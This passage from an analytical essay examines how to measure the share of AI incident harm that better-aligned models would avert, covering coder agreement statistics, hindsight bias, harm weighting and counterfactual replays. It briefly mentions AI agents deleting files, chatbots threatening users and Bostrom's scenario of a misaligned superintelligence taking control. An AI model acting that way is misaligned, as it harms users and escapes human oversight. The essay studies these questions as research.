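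The 179 incidents are 62.6 percent of the 286 workplace incidents and 14.3 percent of all 1,256 collected. Neither figure is an estimate of how common trait mismatches are, because nobody tested the incidents that had dropped out. If all 72 workplace incidents without a matching task had a mismatch, the workplace share would be 87.8 percent. So if the labels are right, the true share by the study's definition is between 62.6 and 87.8 percent. For the whole database, the same reasoning gives a range of 14 to 97 percent, which is too wide to be useful.

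## Measuring how far coders agree

The ranges calculated for the workplace incidents hold only if the study's labels are right, and for most incidents nobody can look up the true cause. Instead, studies usually have two people code the same incidents separately and measure how often they agree. If they often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong. But coders can easily reach high agreement when the cause they are looking for is rare, and two coders who agree may both be wrong.

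### Kappa and rare causes

Suppose two coders read the same 200 incidents and each labels 10 of them as misalignment, but only 5 incidents get the label from both. They also agree on the 185 incidents that neither labelled, so their raw agreement is 190 out of 200, or 95 percent, even though each coder confirmed only half of the other's misalignment cases.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

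kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each coder had picked 10 incidents (5 percent) at random, both would have picked a given incident 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and neither would have picked it 90.25 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Chance agreement is therefore 90.5 percent, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a common scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate". If each coder had instead labelled half of the incidents as misalignment, the same 95 percent raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

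Kappa is also unstable when it depends on so few cases. It would have been 0.58 if the coders had shared 6 incidents instead of 5, and 0.37 if they had shared 4.

Some researchers think kappa is too harsh on rare categories and use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two coders above, AC1 would be 0.94. Both the kappa and AC1 figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the 0.94 wouldn't guess that the coders disagreed about 10 of the 15 incidents that either of them called misalignment. Printing all four counts is safer: 5 labelled by both, 5 by the first coder only, 5 by the second only, and 185 by neither.

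### What the published figures measured

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues checked their workplace study on samples of 100 incidents. Two researchers first judged independently whether each incident had happened at work, with a kappa of 0.79. For the next two questions, which job tasks the AI was doing and whether its traits had caused the incident, GPT-5 answered first and the researchers marked whether they agreed. The kappas were higher, at 0.89 and 0.87. These questions may have been easier, but people also tend to accept a plausible answer they have already been shown, which could have raised the agreement between the researchers. The question about traits matters most here because it was the counterfactual one, and neither researcher answered it independently of GPT-5 in this check.

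The researchers then resolved their disagreements and compared GPT-5 with their consensus. On the workplace and task questions, it scored 0.66 and 0.76, below the human figures. After they rewrote the prompts to remove the errors they had noticed, it scored 0.85 and 0.97 on the same 100 incidents. Part of the improvement comes from fitting the prompts to those incidents, so a fresh sample would have been a better test.

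Allmendinger and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 between their main coding model and a human on 100 incidents, across all labels. This is very little evidence that the two agree about misalignment. If 1 percent of incidents involve misaligned goals, a sample of 100 contains about one, and disagreement about it would barely change the overall kappa. Agreement between the two language models ranged from 0.66 to 0.92, depending on the label and the run. Both were Claude models, so they may well make some of the same mistakes.

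MIT says on its incident tracker's website that the tool's agreement with expert consensus is "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts", and describes the supporting article as forthcoming. For now, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) supports the claim with a pilot study. Two reviewers classified 10 incidents independently and then agreed on consensus labels, and the team compared eight language models' classifications with those labels. The reviewers' own agreement was low, at 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. A model could therefore match that level of agreement on severity without being very reliable.

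On the AI Act question, four of the eight models initially did worse than chance. With a rewritten prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five sets of labels, but it was again tested on the incidents used to improve the prompt. MIT treats gaps of one or two incidents as noise and plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing. Only two of the ten incidents came from the system-safety domain, which contains the code for misaligned goals, so the pilot can't show whether the tool recognises misalignment. In 2025, Mylius estimated from spot-checks that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

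A model also looks better than it is when its agreement with a consensus is compared with the reviewers' agreement with each other. Suppose each of two reviewers gets a yes-or-no label right 80 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and they always reach the correct label after discussion. The reviewers will initially agree with each other 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that is right 70 percent of the time will therefore agree with the consensus more often than the reviewers agree with each other, although it is less accurate than either of them. Comparing the model with individual humans is fairer. Mengesha and colleagues compared theirs with a panel of human assessors and found that its results fell within the range of the humans' results. But they asked whether an incident involved a certain kind of person and a certain kind of event, and a news story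 is more likely to include that information than the cause of the event.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, suggests that causes are harder to code than harms. On 150 incidents, coders' agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for how the system failed, measured by alpha, which can be read much like kappa. For flags that marked a credible worst case, kappa was 0.58. This order makes sense, since reporters usually say who got hurt, less often explain why, and can only speculate about what might have happened.

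Coders can agree about causes when they have better evidence. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which isn't about incidents, two raters with the complete record of each case sorted 30 mistakes by AI judges into seven root causes and reached a kappa of 0.957. The paper attributes this agreement to categories defined by concrete, observable behaviour. A coder who has only a newspaper article can seldom observe much of the behaviour, let alone the aim behind it.

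Small samples can also make agreement look higher than it is. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer at Meta sorted 20 incidents into six classes without seeing the author's labels, and agreed with the author on all 20. Coders who disagree on 14 percent of such incidents would still agree on all 20 in about one sample in twenty. The engineer also described four of the cases as ambiguous, which the perfect kappa does not reflect. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two researchers checked a model's harm labels for 60 Reddit posts and agreed on 71.7 percent of them, with an AC1 of 0.645.

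| Study | What the coders judged | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Whether the incident happened at work | Two humans, coding blind | 0.79 |
| | | Model and human consensus | 0.66, then 0.85 with a new prompt |
| | Which job tasks the AI was doing | Two humans, reviewing the model's answers | 0.89 |
| | | Model and human consensus | 0.76, then 0.97 with a new prompt |
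| | Whether a trait mismatch caused the incident | Two humans, reviewing the model's answers | 0.87 |
| | | Model and human consensus | 0.90 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | All labels together | Model and human | 0.92 |
| | Type of risk | Two language models | 0.88–0.90 |
| | Where the harm first arose | Two language models | 0.73–0.80 |
| | Who provided the system | Two language models | 0.86–0.92 |
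| | Who deployed the system | Two language models | 0.66–0.84 |
| MIT | Severity of harm | Two humans, coding blind | 0.31 (weighted kappa) |
| | Risk level under the AI Act | Two humans, coding blind | 0.56 (weighted kappa) |
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Type of harm | Coders, before consensus | 0.73 (alpha) |
| | How the system failed | Coders, before consensus | 0.67 (alpha) |
| | Credible worst case | Coders, before consensus | 0.58 |
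| *Evaluation Blindness* | Class of failure | Author and an engineer, coding blind | 1.00 |
| *Move Fast and Mend Things* | Whether the model's harm labels were right | Two humans, reviewing the model's answers | 0.645 (AC1) |

### Agreeing on the same mistake

When two coders read the same article, their judgments aren't independent, because its wording influences both. Both will probably lean towards misalignment if the reporter wrote that a chatbot "went rogue", and away from it if the reporter quoted the company's account of a "glitch". The quality of the source matters too. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models from different developers to classify 6,639 incidents. Most records were technical security advisories, but 342 were news summaries from AIAAIC, and the paper warns that its counts for those are based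 on weaker measurement.

Agreement among coders doesn't prove that their code is right, as the explanation Anthropic later withdrew shows. A hundred coders who had read only the July report might all have blamed the test's faulty setup, and that code would still have been wrong or at least incomplete.

The same limit applies to the workplace study. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their counterfactual question can't establish causation the way a controlled experiment would, but they cite their high kappa as support for the answers. The kappa shows that two people found GPT-5's answers reasonable, but neither the two people nor GPT-5 could observe what a more precise system would have done.

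### Where coders are likely to disagree

Four distinctions probably cause most of the trouble in coding for alignment, and none of the figures in the table isolates any of them.

When a company ignores a harm it could have foreseen, coders have to decide whether it was negligent or intended the harm. Hoffmann's rule treats such cases as unintentional by default. Two coders who follow it will usually agree, but only because they apply the same default when they don't know whether the company intended the harm.

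Misuse is also hard to separate from harm by design. Hoffmann could not tell them apart in 48 of 200 incidents because facts were missing, so that count doesn't measure how often two coders would disagree. Allmendinger and colleagues record whether the harm came from the system's intended use or from misuse, but their methods section gives separate figures for only five labels, and this isn't one of them.

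When a model makes a false statement, coders have to decide whether it invented something it had reason to doubt. The engineer who coded for *Evaluation Blindness* flagged invented legal advice and citations as ambiguous, but the doubt was about whether to classify them by mechanism (hallucination) or by consequence (legal liability). Nobody asked whether the model had reason to doubt its output. Coders would perhaps disagree most on this question, because the news report normally contains nothing that could settle it.

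For the agent incidents, coders have to decide whether the setup or the model's aims were at fault. Anthropic's change of mind and the investigators' three accounts of the Hugging Face attack suggest that this is difficult, but neither is a test in which coders read the same file. Ordinary coders would probably disagree at least as much as the investigators did, though no figure shows how much.

### Preventable deaths in hospitals

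Medical researchers have asked a similar counterfactual question for much longer. When a patient dies in hospital, they give the records to experienced doctors and ask whether better care would have saved the patient.

For *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (JAMA, 2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had 14 trained internists review 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals, producing 383 reviews in total. Among patients who had been receiving active care, the reviewers rated 22.7 percent of deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable. The reliability of these ratings was only 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though the reviewers were specialists with full medical records, which is far more than an incident coder usually has.

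Hayward and Hofer also asked the reviewers for probabilities. On average, the reviewers estimated that 6 percent of the patients would have left hospital alive with the best possible care. The estimate fell to 0.5 percent when Hayward and Hofer counted only patients who would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health, and corrected for variability and skew in the ratings.

Both changes are relevant to AI incidents. The first was to the question, because a patient who leaves hospital alive may still die a week later. Similarly, a voice generator that refuses to help a fraudster prevents little harm if he robs the same woman a few days later. The second was to the statistics. If a death had almost no chance of being preventable, a reviewer can overestimate that chance by much more than they can underestimate it, so random errors don't cancel out.

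Later reviews used other hospitals and slightly different questions. In *Preventable deaths due to problems in care in English acute hospitals*, Hogan, Healey and colleagues (2012) examined 1,000 deaths from 2009 at ten hospitals. Reviewers judged that 5.2 percent had at least a 50 percent chance of having been preventable. Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues (2020) pooled eight studies in *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* and estimated 3.1 percent. Reviewers who disagree about individual patients can therefore still produce fairly similar totals, all well below the 22.7 percent for "possibly preventable". This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to estimate a share of incidents and doesn't rely on the verdict in any single case, but similar totals could also reflect a bias that all the reviewers share.

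### Hindsight bias

One such bias comes from knowing the outcome. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of real cases in which a patient was injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings in which the anaesthetists judged the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

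Incident coders face hindsight bias in every case, because nearly all the cases in a database of harms ended badly. Once a coder knows that a legal citation was invented, it seems obvious that the tool should have flagged it as doubtful. Hindsight probably raises both the number of incidents coded as misalignment and the estimated chance that an aligned model would have acted differently. The effect should be strongest in tragic cases. A coder who would otherwise barely notice a chatbot's vague answer to an unhappy teenager may judge it harshly if the teenager later died.

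Coders can reduce the bias by reading each case only up to the model's decision, writing down what an aligned model would have done, and then reading the outcome. Some bias remains because they know the case came from an incident database. Mixing in harmless interactions with similar systems would help, because coders could no longer assume something was about to go wrong.

### How false positives swamp a rare cause

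Suppose that 20 of 1,000 incidents involved misalignment. A coder recognises 80 percent of these cases (the coder's sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 percent of the others (the specificity). The coder finds 16 of the 20 but also mislabels 49 of the other 980, so only about a quarter of the 65 flagged incidents involved misalignment. The coder would report misalignment in 6.5 percent of incidents when the true figure is 2 percent.

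A second coder of the same quality helps if the two coders' errors are independent. Both would label about 13 of the real cases but only two or three of the others, so most of the incidents on their shared list would be real cases. Yet their kappa would be only about 0.18. If the second coder made exactly the same errors as the first, perhaps because both believed the same misleading articles, their kappa would be 1 even though three-quarters of the shared list would still be wrong.

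Anyone who knows the error rates can correct the total:

true share = (coded share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numbers above give (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, which is right. But the correction is very sensitive to the specificity. If the coder assumed a specificity of 94 percent, the formula would give about 7 real cases, and at 96 percent it would give about 33. To estimate a specificity of 95 percent to within one percentage point, the coder would need roughly 1,800 incidents already known not to involve misalignment. That is more than the 1,460 incidents that Mengesha and colleagues counted in the whole AI Incident Database, so in practice the coder can only report a range.

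False positives have the greatest effect when the cause is rare. If 400 of the 1,000 incidents had been caused by misalignment, the same coder would have labelled 350 as misalignment, 320 of them correctly.

### A protocol for coding and reporting

1. Write the rules before coding, including one for each of the four hard distinctions. Define the codes by observable conduct where possible. "The agent continued after it had written that the action was forbidden" is easier to apply than "the agent had bad aims". Test the rules on practice incidents and then leave them alone.

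2. Have two people code every incident without seeing each other's answers or a model's. This is feasible for a few hundred incidents, and the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes a similar arrangement, in which two annotators classified each incident independently before peer review and random quality checks. If a language model also codes the sample, tune its prompt on different incidents.

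3. Show the coders the facts up to the model's decision first. They record what an aligned model would have done under each reading, and only then read about the harm and estimate whether it would have happened anyway.

4. Ask for probabilities, and for a note of whether each cause is known or only potential, the distinction that Paeth and colleagues recommend for incomplete reports.

5. Add a separate set of perhaps 100 incidents in which misalignment is more likely, such as chatbot threats and agents that deleted files. A random sample of 200 may contain too few cases to measure agreement on misalignment at all. These extra incidents should not enter the estimated share, and their kappa should be reported separately, because kappa depends on how common a cause is.

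6. Include a few incidents for which a developer later published logs or experiments, but give the coders only the early press reports. This is a small test of whether they are right, and not merely of whether they agree. Coders who already know the later findings should skip these cases.

7. Let the coders discuss their disagreements, but keep the original answers. For each one, record whether the cause was a missing fact, an unclear rule or a real difference of judgement. Only an unclear rule can be fixed by rewriting the codebook.

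8. Publish the four counts for each cause, along with kappa and its margin of error. Report the probabilities for each of the three readings too, since two coders may agree under the user reading and differ under the affected-party reading. Give the total from each coder's original answers as well as from the consensus. If one coder finds 8 cases of misalignment and the other finds 19, readers should see both numbers, even if the coders later settled on 12.

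## Calculating the share of harm averted

Once every incident in a sample has a probability, the coder can combine them into one figure:

share averted = sum of (hᵢ × pᵢ) / sum of hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the amount of harm in incident i, and pᵢ is the probability, taken from the step-by-step test, that a model aligned in the chosen sense would have averted it. If alignment might have only reduced the harm, pᵢ is the expected fraction averted, which was a quarter for the hypothetical $200,000 fraud.

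Both sums include the incidents marked "unclear". The coder can give each of these a low and a high probability and calculate the share twice.

If every incident counts equally, each hᵢ is 1 and the share is just the average of the probabilities.

### An invented sample of 200 incidents

Every number in this example is an assumption. The sample has 90 cases of misuse, 70 capability failures, 30 structural cases and 10 cases of misalignment, and each incident causes one unit of harm.

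Under the user reading, if an aligned model had a 0.9 probability of preventing each misalignment case and would have prevented none of the others, it would have averted an expected 9 of the 200 incidents, or 4.5 percent.

Under the developer reading, assume that 60 of the 90 misuse cases broke the developer's policy, that an aligned model would refuse 90 percent of those requests, and that half of the people refused would find no other tool. This adds 60 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 27 averted incidents, bringing the total to 36, or 18 percent.

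Under the affected-party reading, the same refusal rates apply to all 90 misuse cases, whatever the policy was. If the model also averts 40 percent of the capability failures, for example by marking doubtful passages, and 20 percent of the structural cases, it averts 83.5 incidents in total, or about 42 percent.

| Cause | Incidents | User reading | Developer reading | Affected-party reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
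| Misuse | 90 | 0 | 60 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 27 | 90 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 40.5 |
| Capability failure | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 × 0.4 = 28 |
| Structural | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 × 0.2 = 6 |
| Misalignment | 10 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total averted | 200 | 9 (4.5%) | 36 (18%) | 83.5 (42%) |

The zeros for capability failures under the user and developer readings are hard to defend. A urologist wants the AI scribe to mark a doubtful passage as much as her patient does, and the false face match and the invented case law each got the same figure under all three readings. If alignment averts 40 percent of capability failures under every reading, the user share rises to 18.5 percent and the developer share to 32 percent, while the affected-party share stays the same. The highest share is then a little over twice the lowest, instead of nine times the lowest.

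The results also depend heavily on how easily people can switch tools. In the Florida voice-clone case, the estimated chance that a refusal would have stopped the fraud was only 20 percent. Replacing the table's 0.5 with 0.2 lowers the developer share from 18 to 10 percent and the affected-party share from 42 to 30 percent.

### When one incident outweighs the rest

If one of the ten misalignment cases carries 201 units of harm and the other 199 incidents carry one unit each, total harm is 400 units, of which the misalignment cases account for 210. Under the user reading, alignment averts 0.9 × 210 = 189 units, so the share rises from 4.5 to about 47 percent, even though the coder's judgements about causes haven't changed.

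If the very harmful incident had been a fraud, the user share would have been 9 out of 400, or about 2 percent. If the coder had given the large misalignment case a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the share would have been 27 percent instead of 47. It makes sense to spend much more time on the worst few incidents than on the others, and to state how much the total depends on them.

A random sample can easily miss such an incident. If there is one in a population of 2,000, a sample of 200 has a 90 percent chance of missing it, and the weighted share would then leave out the worst event. It is better to code every incident above some level of severity and draw a random sample from the rest. If the coder samples one in ten of the milder incidents, each sampled incident counts ten times in both sums.

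The equal-weight share is still worth reporting because it is less sensitive to single events and measures how often alignment would have helped.

### Putting deaths, money and rights on one scale

Weighting incidents by harm requires a way to compare different kinds of harm, such as deaths and financial losses. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten come from an earlier taxonomy by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation.

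MIT FutureTech, a research group, used a closely related scale when it asked experts to forecast AI harms. Four of its ten categories are enough to show the difficulty:

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Limited restrictions at most | A contained leak of basic data at most |
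| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant or severe restrictions on thousands of people | Up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major violations affecting thousands | Up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting up to millions | More than 1 million people |
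| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Complete loss of rights | Total surveillance |

Using the level numbers as weights would be a mistake. The $15,000 that the Florida mother lost is level 2 and the death of one teenager is level 3, so the fraud would count for two-thirds as much as the death. Up to level 4, the upper limit for money at each level is 100 times the limit at the level below, so the weights could instead be 1, 100, 10,000 and so on. The death would then count as much as 100 such frauds. But an incident with one death would still count as much as an incident with 99 deaths, because both are level 3.

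Mylius, who built the first version of the tracker, explicitly did not claim that a given level means the same amount of harm in different categories. The rights column shows why, because its levels above 1 cover only violations that affect thousands of people. A case in which police hold an innocent man at gunpoint therefore has no obvious place in the column, although most people would rather lose $10,000 than go through that.

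The lowest level, "negligible", is also a problem because the tracker uses it even when an incident has no reported harm of a given type. Scoring it as one unit would add a dozen units to nearly every incident for harms that never happened. Scoring it as zero avoids this but, if the thresholds are those in the table, also leaves out a pensioner's loss of $9,000.

Harms in different categories are also hard to add up. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten incidents. Two of them, a wave of non-consensual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok (about 6,700 images an hour at its peak) and psychological harm from talking to chatbots, reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none. The scale had no rule for combining levels across categories. MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level that applied,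 but this gives an incident with one kind of level 3 harm the same rating as an incident with five.

Gomez and colleagues also found that nobody could apply the but-for test to a single image or conversation in these two cases. To use the formula, the coder can treat the whole series as one incident and let pᵢ be the fraction of the series' total harm that alignment would have averted.

Laws can also imply an exchange rate between casualties and money, probably unintentionally. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, applies to some kinds of incident only if they kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Someone who regards the two thresholds as equally bad is valuing each victim at about $20 million. On MIT FutureTech's scale, however, 51 deaths are level 3 and $1 billion of damage is level 4, so the scale and the law rank the two events differently.

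Another drawback of an older scale on the AI Incident Database is that its "critical" level includes both events that killed many people and events that almost did. This may suit a safety engineer, but a coder measuring harm would have to separate the two.

The simplest solution is to report each kind of harm separately. A coder can give the share of deaths, of money lost, and of wrongful arrests that alignment would have averted. This produces three numbers instead of one, but it avoids setting an exchange rate between harms. Anyone who wants a single total can choose a rate, such as $10 million per death, and state it. At that rate, one death outweighs 666 frauds of $15,000, so the total will mostly reflect the incidents in which somebody died.

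### Shares that add up to more than 100 percent

An aligned research tool would have had an estimated 35 percent chance of preventing the false citations in the Johannesburg court filing. A lawyer who looked up the cases would have had perhaps a 95 percent chance. These add up to 130 percent because in some scenarios either remedy would have worked on its own.

The same happens across a sample. Suppose alignment would have averted 42 percent of harm, access controls 30 percent and human review 45 percent, which adds up to 117 percent. Together, the three would have averted between 45 and 100 percent. The figure would be 45 percent if alignment and access controls worked only where human review would also have worked. To find the actual figure, the coder has to judge whether each incident would have happened even with all three in place.

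Published shares for other remedies are high. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) examines 52 incidents with AI agents and language models, and classifies 40 of them (77 percent) as fully preventable by controls around the model, such as permission gates, output filters and sandboxes. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines whether something could have stopped the system in 1,213 incidents, and puts the share of cases where a stop was possible but missing at 65.0 percent. In these cases, either the technology or the legal power to stop the system was lacking. Both results are compatible with the workplace study's 83.6 percent for misaligned AI, because the samples differ and one incident can count towards all three shares.

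All these figures also depend on how generous the counterfactual is. *The Law of Stop* found that every incident it examined could have been stopped, at least in principle. A test that every incident passes helps little in choosing between remedies, and this one ignores how likely anyone was to use the stop in time.

Some researchers avoid double counting by assigning each case a single cause. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) does this for AI agent sessions that went wrong. The coder chooses the failure whose prevention would have most reduced the bad outcome, and the mitigation must be concrete, so "reason better" does not qualify. Under such a rule, the shares can't add up to more than 100 percent. But the court filing would be credited entirely to human review, and alignment would get no credit for any incident in which it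 was the second-best remedy, even by a narrow margin.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit more evenly. The coder averages what each remedy adds when it comes first and when it comes second. If the two remedies for the court filing are independent, alignment adds 35 percentage points when it comes first and 1.75 when the lawyer already checks the cases, for an average of 18.4. Checking averages 78.4. The two add up to 96.8 percent, the chance that at least one would have worked. The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit, but alignment alone would still have had a 35 percent chance of working.

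### Rough bounds from published counts

Nobody has published a share averted for a random sample of incidents under the three readings, but the existing cause codes limit what it could be. These limits apply to the number of incidents, not the amount of harm.

The lower bound under the user reading is close to zero, because at most 8 of the 988 incidents in the database's older classification have the label for misaligned goals.

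The ceiling is based on the assumption that users got what they wanted in every incident involving malicious actors and that alignment would have averted all the others. In an earlier set of figures from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, malicious actors were involved in 35 percent of all incidents and 57 percent of those from 2025, so the ceiling is 65 percent for the whole database and 43 percent for 2025. Hoffmann's codes give a lower ceiling of 44.5 percent for the whole database, assuming that alignment with the user can help only where the system itself failed.

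The counts give no useful upper bound for the other two readings, since an aligned model might have refused in nearly every case of misuse. The result depends heavily on the 48 incidents that Hoffmann could not assign to either misuse or harm by design. If all of them came from general models with a policy against such use, and refusals prevented 45 percent of them (0.9 × 0.5), they would add almost 11 percentage points to the developer share, but they would add nothing if they all came from apps built for harm.

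A narrower range requires assumed probabilities. The table uses Hoffmann's share for AI failures and MIT's share for malicious use, and groups the remainder as "everything else." For AI failures, the probabilities range from 10 percent (the false face match) to 35 percent (the court filing). For malicious use, the low figures come from the Florida voice clone and the high figures from the invented sample. For everything else, the upper figure under the affected-party reading comes from the Amazon Flex dismissals.

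| Kind of incident | Share of incidents | User reading | Developer reading | Affected-party reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure | 44.5% | 10–35% | 10–35% | 10–35% |
| Malicious use | 35% | 0% | 7–30% | 10–45% |
| Everything else | 20.5% | 0% | 0% | 0–40% |
| Share averted | 100% | 4–16% | 7–26% | 8–40% |

These ranges are not confidence intervals. They depend on the assumptions that a handful of cases cover the range of typical probabilities and that no incident is both an AI failure and malicious use, although Hoffmann allows several mechanisms per incident. The two shares come from different coders and different sets of incidents, and both may contain coding errors. An aligned model could avert a larger share of harm than the upper figures if, for example, refusals deterred more fraudsters than in the invented sample.

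### Replaying fatal crashes with another driver

Road safety researchers can sometimes replace such guesses with a simulation. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo used police records to reconstruct how each vehicle moved before impact in the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They then simulated each crash again with Waymo's driving software replacing one human driver at a time.

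Enough information was available to simulate 72 crashes. In each crash, the initiator made the first unexpected move and the responder had to react to it. The software took the initiator's role in 52 simulations and the responder's in 39, for a total of 91.

The software avoided every crash in the initiator role. In the responder role, it avoided 82 percent of crashes and made another 10 percent less severe. It changed nothing in the remaining 8 percent, all of which involved another vehicle hitting its car from behind. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the software avoided or mitigated the crash in all 20 simulations that involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

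The perfect score for initiators is not very surprising, because software that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will not start a crash that began when a driver sped through a red light. The responder role is a harder test, because the other driver still makes the same mistake.

Replay is much more practical than waiting for real crashes. Fatal crashes are so rare that, by estimates the paper cites, an automated driver would need to drive over 10 billion miles before anyone could show statistically that it prevents them.

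Scanlon and colleagues don't present their results as a full estimate of safety. Each simulation has a single outcome, although the police data left some doubt about exactly how the vehicles moved and the software's performance could vary. The sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't include new kinds of crash that the software might cause. Incident databases have the same gap when used to judge an aligned model. Another limitation is that Waymo was testing its own product.

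Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later made a more demanding comparison in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*. They simulated a human driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. No real person drives this way, but the model is a better benchmark than the people who crashed. The simulated driver took over only once a conflict had begun, so it faced the same 16 emergencies as Waymo's software. Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions (75 percent) and the human model prevented 10 (62.5 percent). With so few cases, a difference of two collisions is weak evidence by itself.

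Counting events and weighting them by harm give different results here too. The software prevented 75 percent of the collisions but removed 93 percent of the risk of serious injury, because it also made some of the remaining crashes milder. The figures for the human model were 62.5 and 84 percent.

The second comparison, which uses the attentive human model, is also closer to the question about alignment because it keeps human reactions and changes mainly whether the driver is paying attention. Replacing a person with Waymo's software changes attention, reaction time, eyesight and respect for the law all at once, much as replacing one AI model with another usually changes both aims and abilities.

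Investigators can replay a crash with a different driver because the interval that matters lasts a few seconds and is governed by physics. They can estimate speeds and positions, and the other car would move much as it did, whoever drove the first one. Replay is much harder for a long series of chatbot conversations. If the chatbot had answered differently on the first evening, the user might have written something else on the second, and no reliable model can predict what.

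News reports seldom provide even the starting conditions. *From Incidents to Insights* points out that AI incident databases have nothing like aviation's system of investigators, and cites critics who say media reports contain too little detail for developers to avoid repeating mistakes. To replay the AI scribe's error, a researcher would need the recording, the model version and its settings. An article about a false entry in a medical record normally includes none of these.

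Even with all three, a replay would supply only the chance that an aligned model would have acted differently, which is one of the probabilities that make up pᵢ. It could show that another model flags the sentence about psychedelic mushrooms in, say, 80 out of 100 runs, but the coder would still have to estimate the chance that this doctor would have read the flag.

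## What the share says about research priorities

Some researchers think aligning individual models should come first because it is the bottleneck for addressing every other risk from AI. Their best argument is that if developers eventually build systems that can outwit people and those systems are misaligned, they will take control, and it will no longer matter how well we regulated deepfakes or shared the gains from automation. If the systems are aligned, they can help us solve whatever problems remain.

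Nick Bostrom's 2014 argument about superintelligence is a well-known source of this view. As Nicholas Agar summarises it in *Don’t worry about superintelligence*, an AI that repeatedly improves itself could become able to wipe out humanity and might adopt that goal, so we desperately need a way to control it. Agar thinks it rational to assume that we will find one. Rob Bensinger takes a milder position in the comments under Krueger's post. He thinks global totalitarianism would remain a small but non-negligible risk after we had solved alignment, and he sees a larger risk that developers without moral humility would do lasting damage that falls short of totalitarianism.

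*Alignment is not all you need* is a forum post by a staff member of the AI safety organisation BlueDot Impact. One commenter on the post argues that if AI shared human values, people would not need to keep any economic power, because the AI would use the economy's resources for their benefit.

### Harm now and harm later

The bottleneck claim can mean that poor alignment already explains most of the harm AI does, or that alignment will determine most of the harm from future, more capable systems, which is the version Bostrom's argument addresses. The closest thing to published support for the claim about present harm is the workplace study that attributed 83.6 percent of incidents to misaligned AI, but that study counted lack of skill as misalignment.

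If better alignment would have averted only a low share of incidents, that is direct evidence against the claim about present harm. The rough ranges calculated earlier go no higher than 40 percent of incidents, even for a model that gives weight to everyone's interests, so "most" looks wrong for the number of incidents. It could still be right for the amount of harm, since one very severe incident can outweigh hundreds of others. Nobody knows what share of the harms the press never reported would have been averted.

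The same low share hardly affects the claim about future systems. Suppose a reader is 60 percent confident that alignment will decide most future harm. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance of seeing a low share today if she is right, because current systems are weak, and a 90 percent chance if she is wrong. After seeing a low share, her confidence should be:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 57 percent

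If her view had implied only a 30 percent chance of a low share, her confidence would have fallen to 33 percent. How much the share should change her confidence depends on what she expected beforehand, and few people have written down their expectations.

What the share implies for research priorities also depends on what "alignment" means. *Alignment is not all you need* uses the word for intent alignment with an AI's creators. After its author explained this, a commenter admitted using the word in two senses and agreed that a group whose AI merely obeyed it could control the whole economy. The author in turn granted that an AI acting in humanity's best interests would probably be enough to solve concentrated power and lost incomes, though it would make coordination between developers harder. Much of their disagreement was about which kind of alignment they were discussing. Similarly, a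 low share under the user reading is not evidence against the view that models aligned with everyone's interests would prevent most harm.

### Why past incidents may be a poor guide

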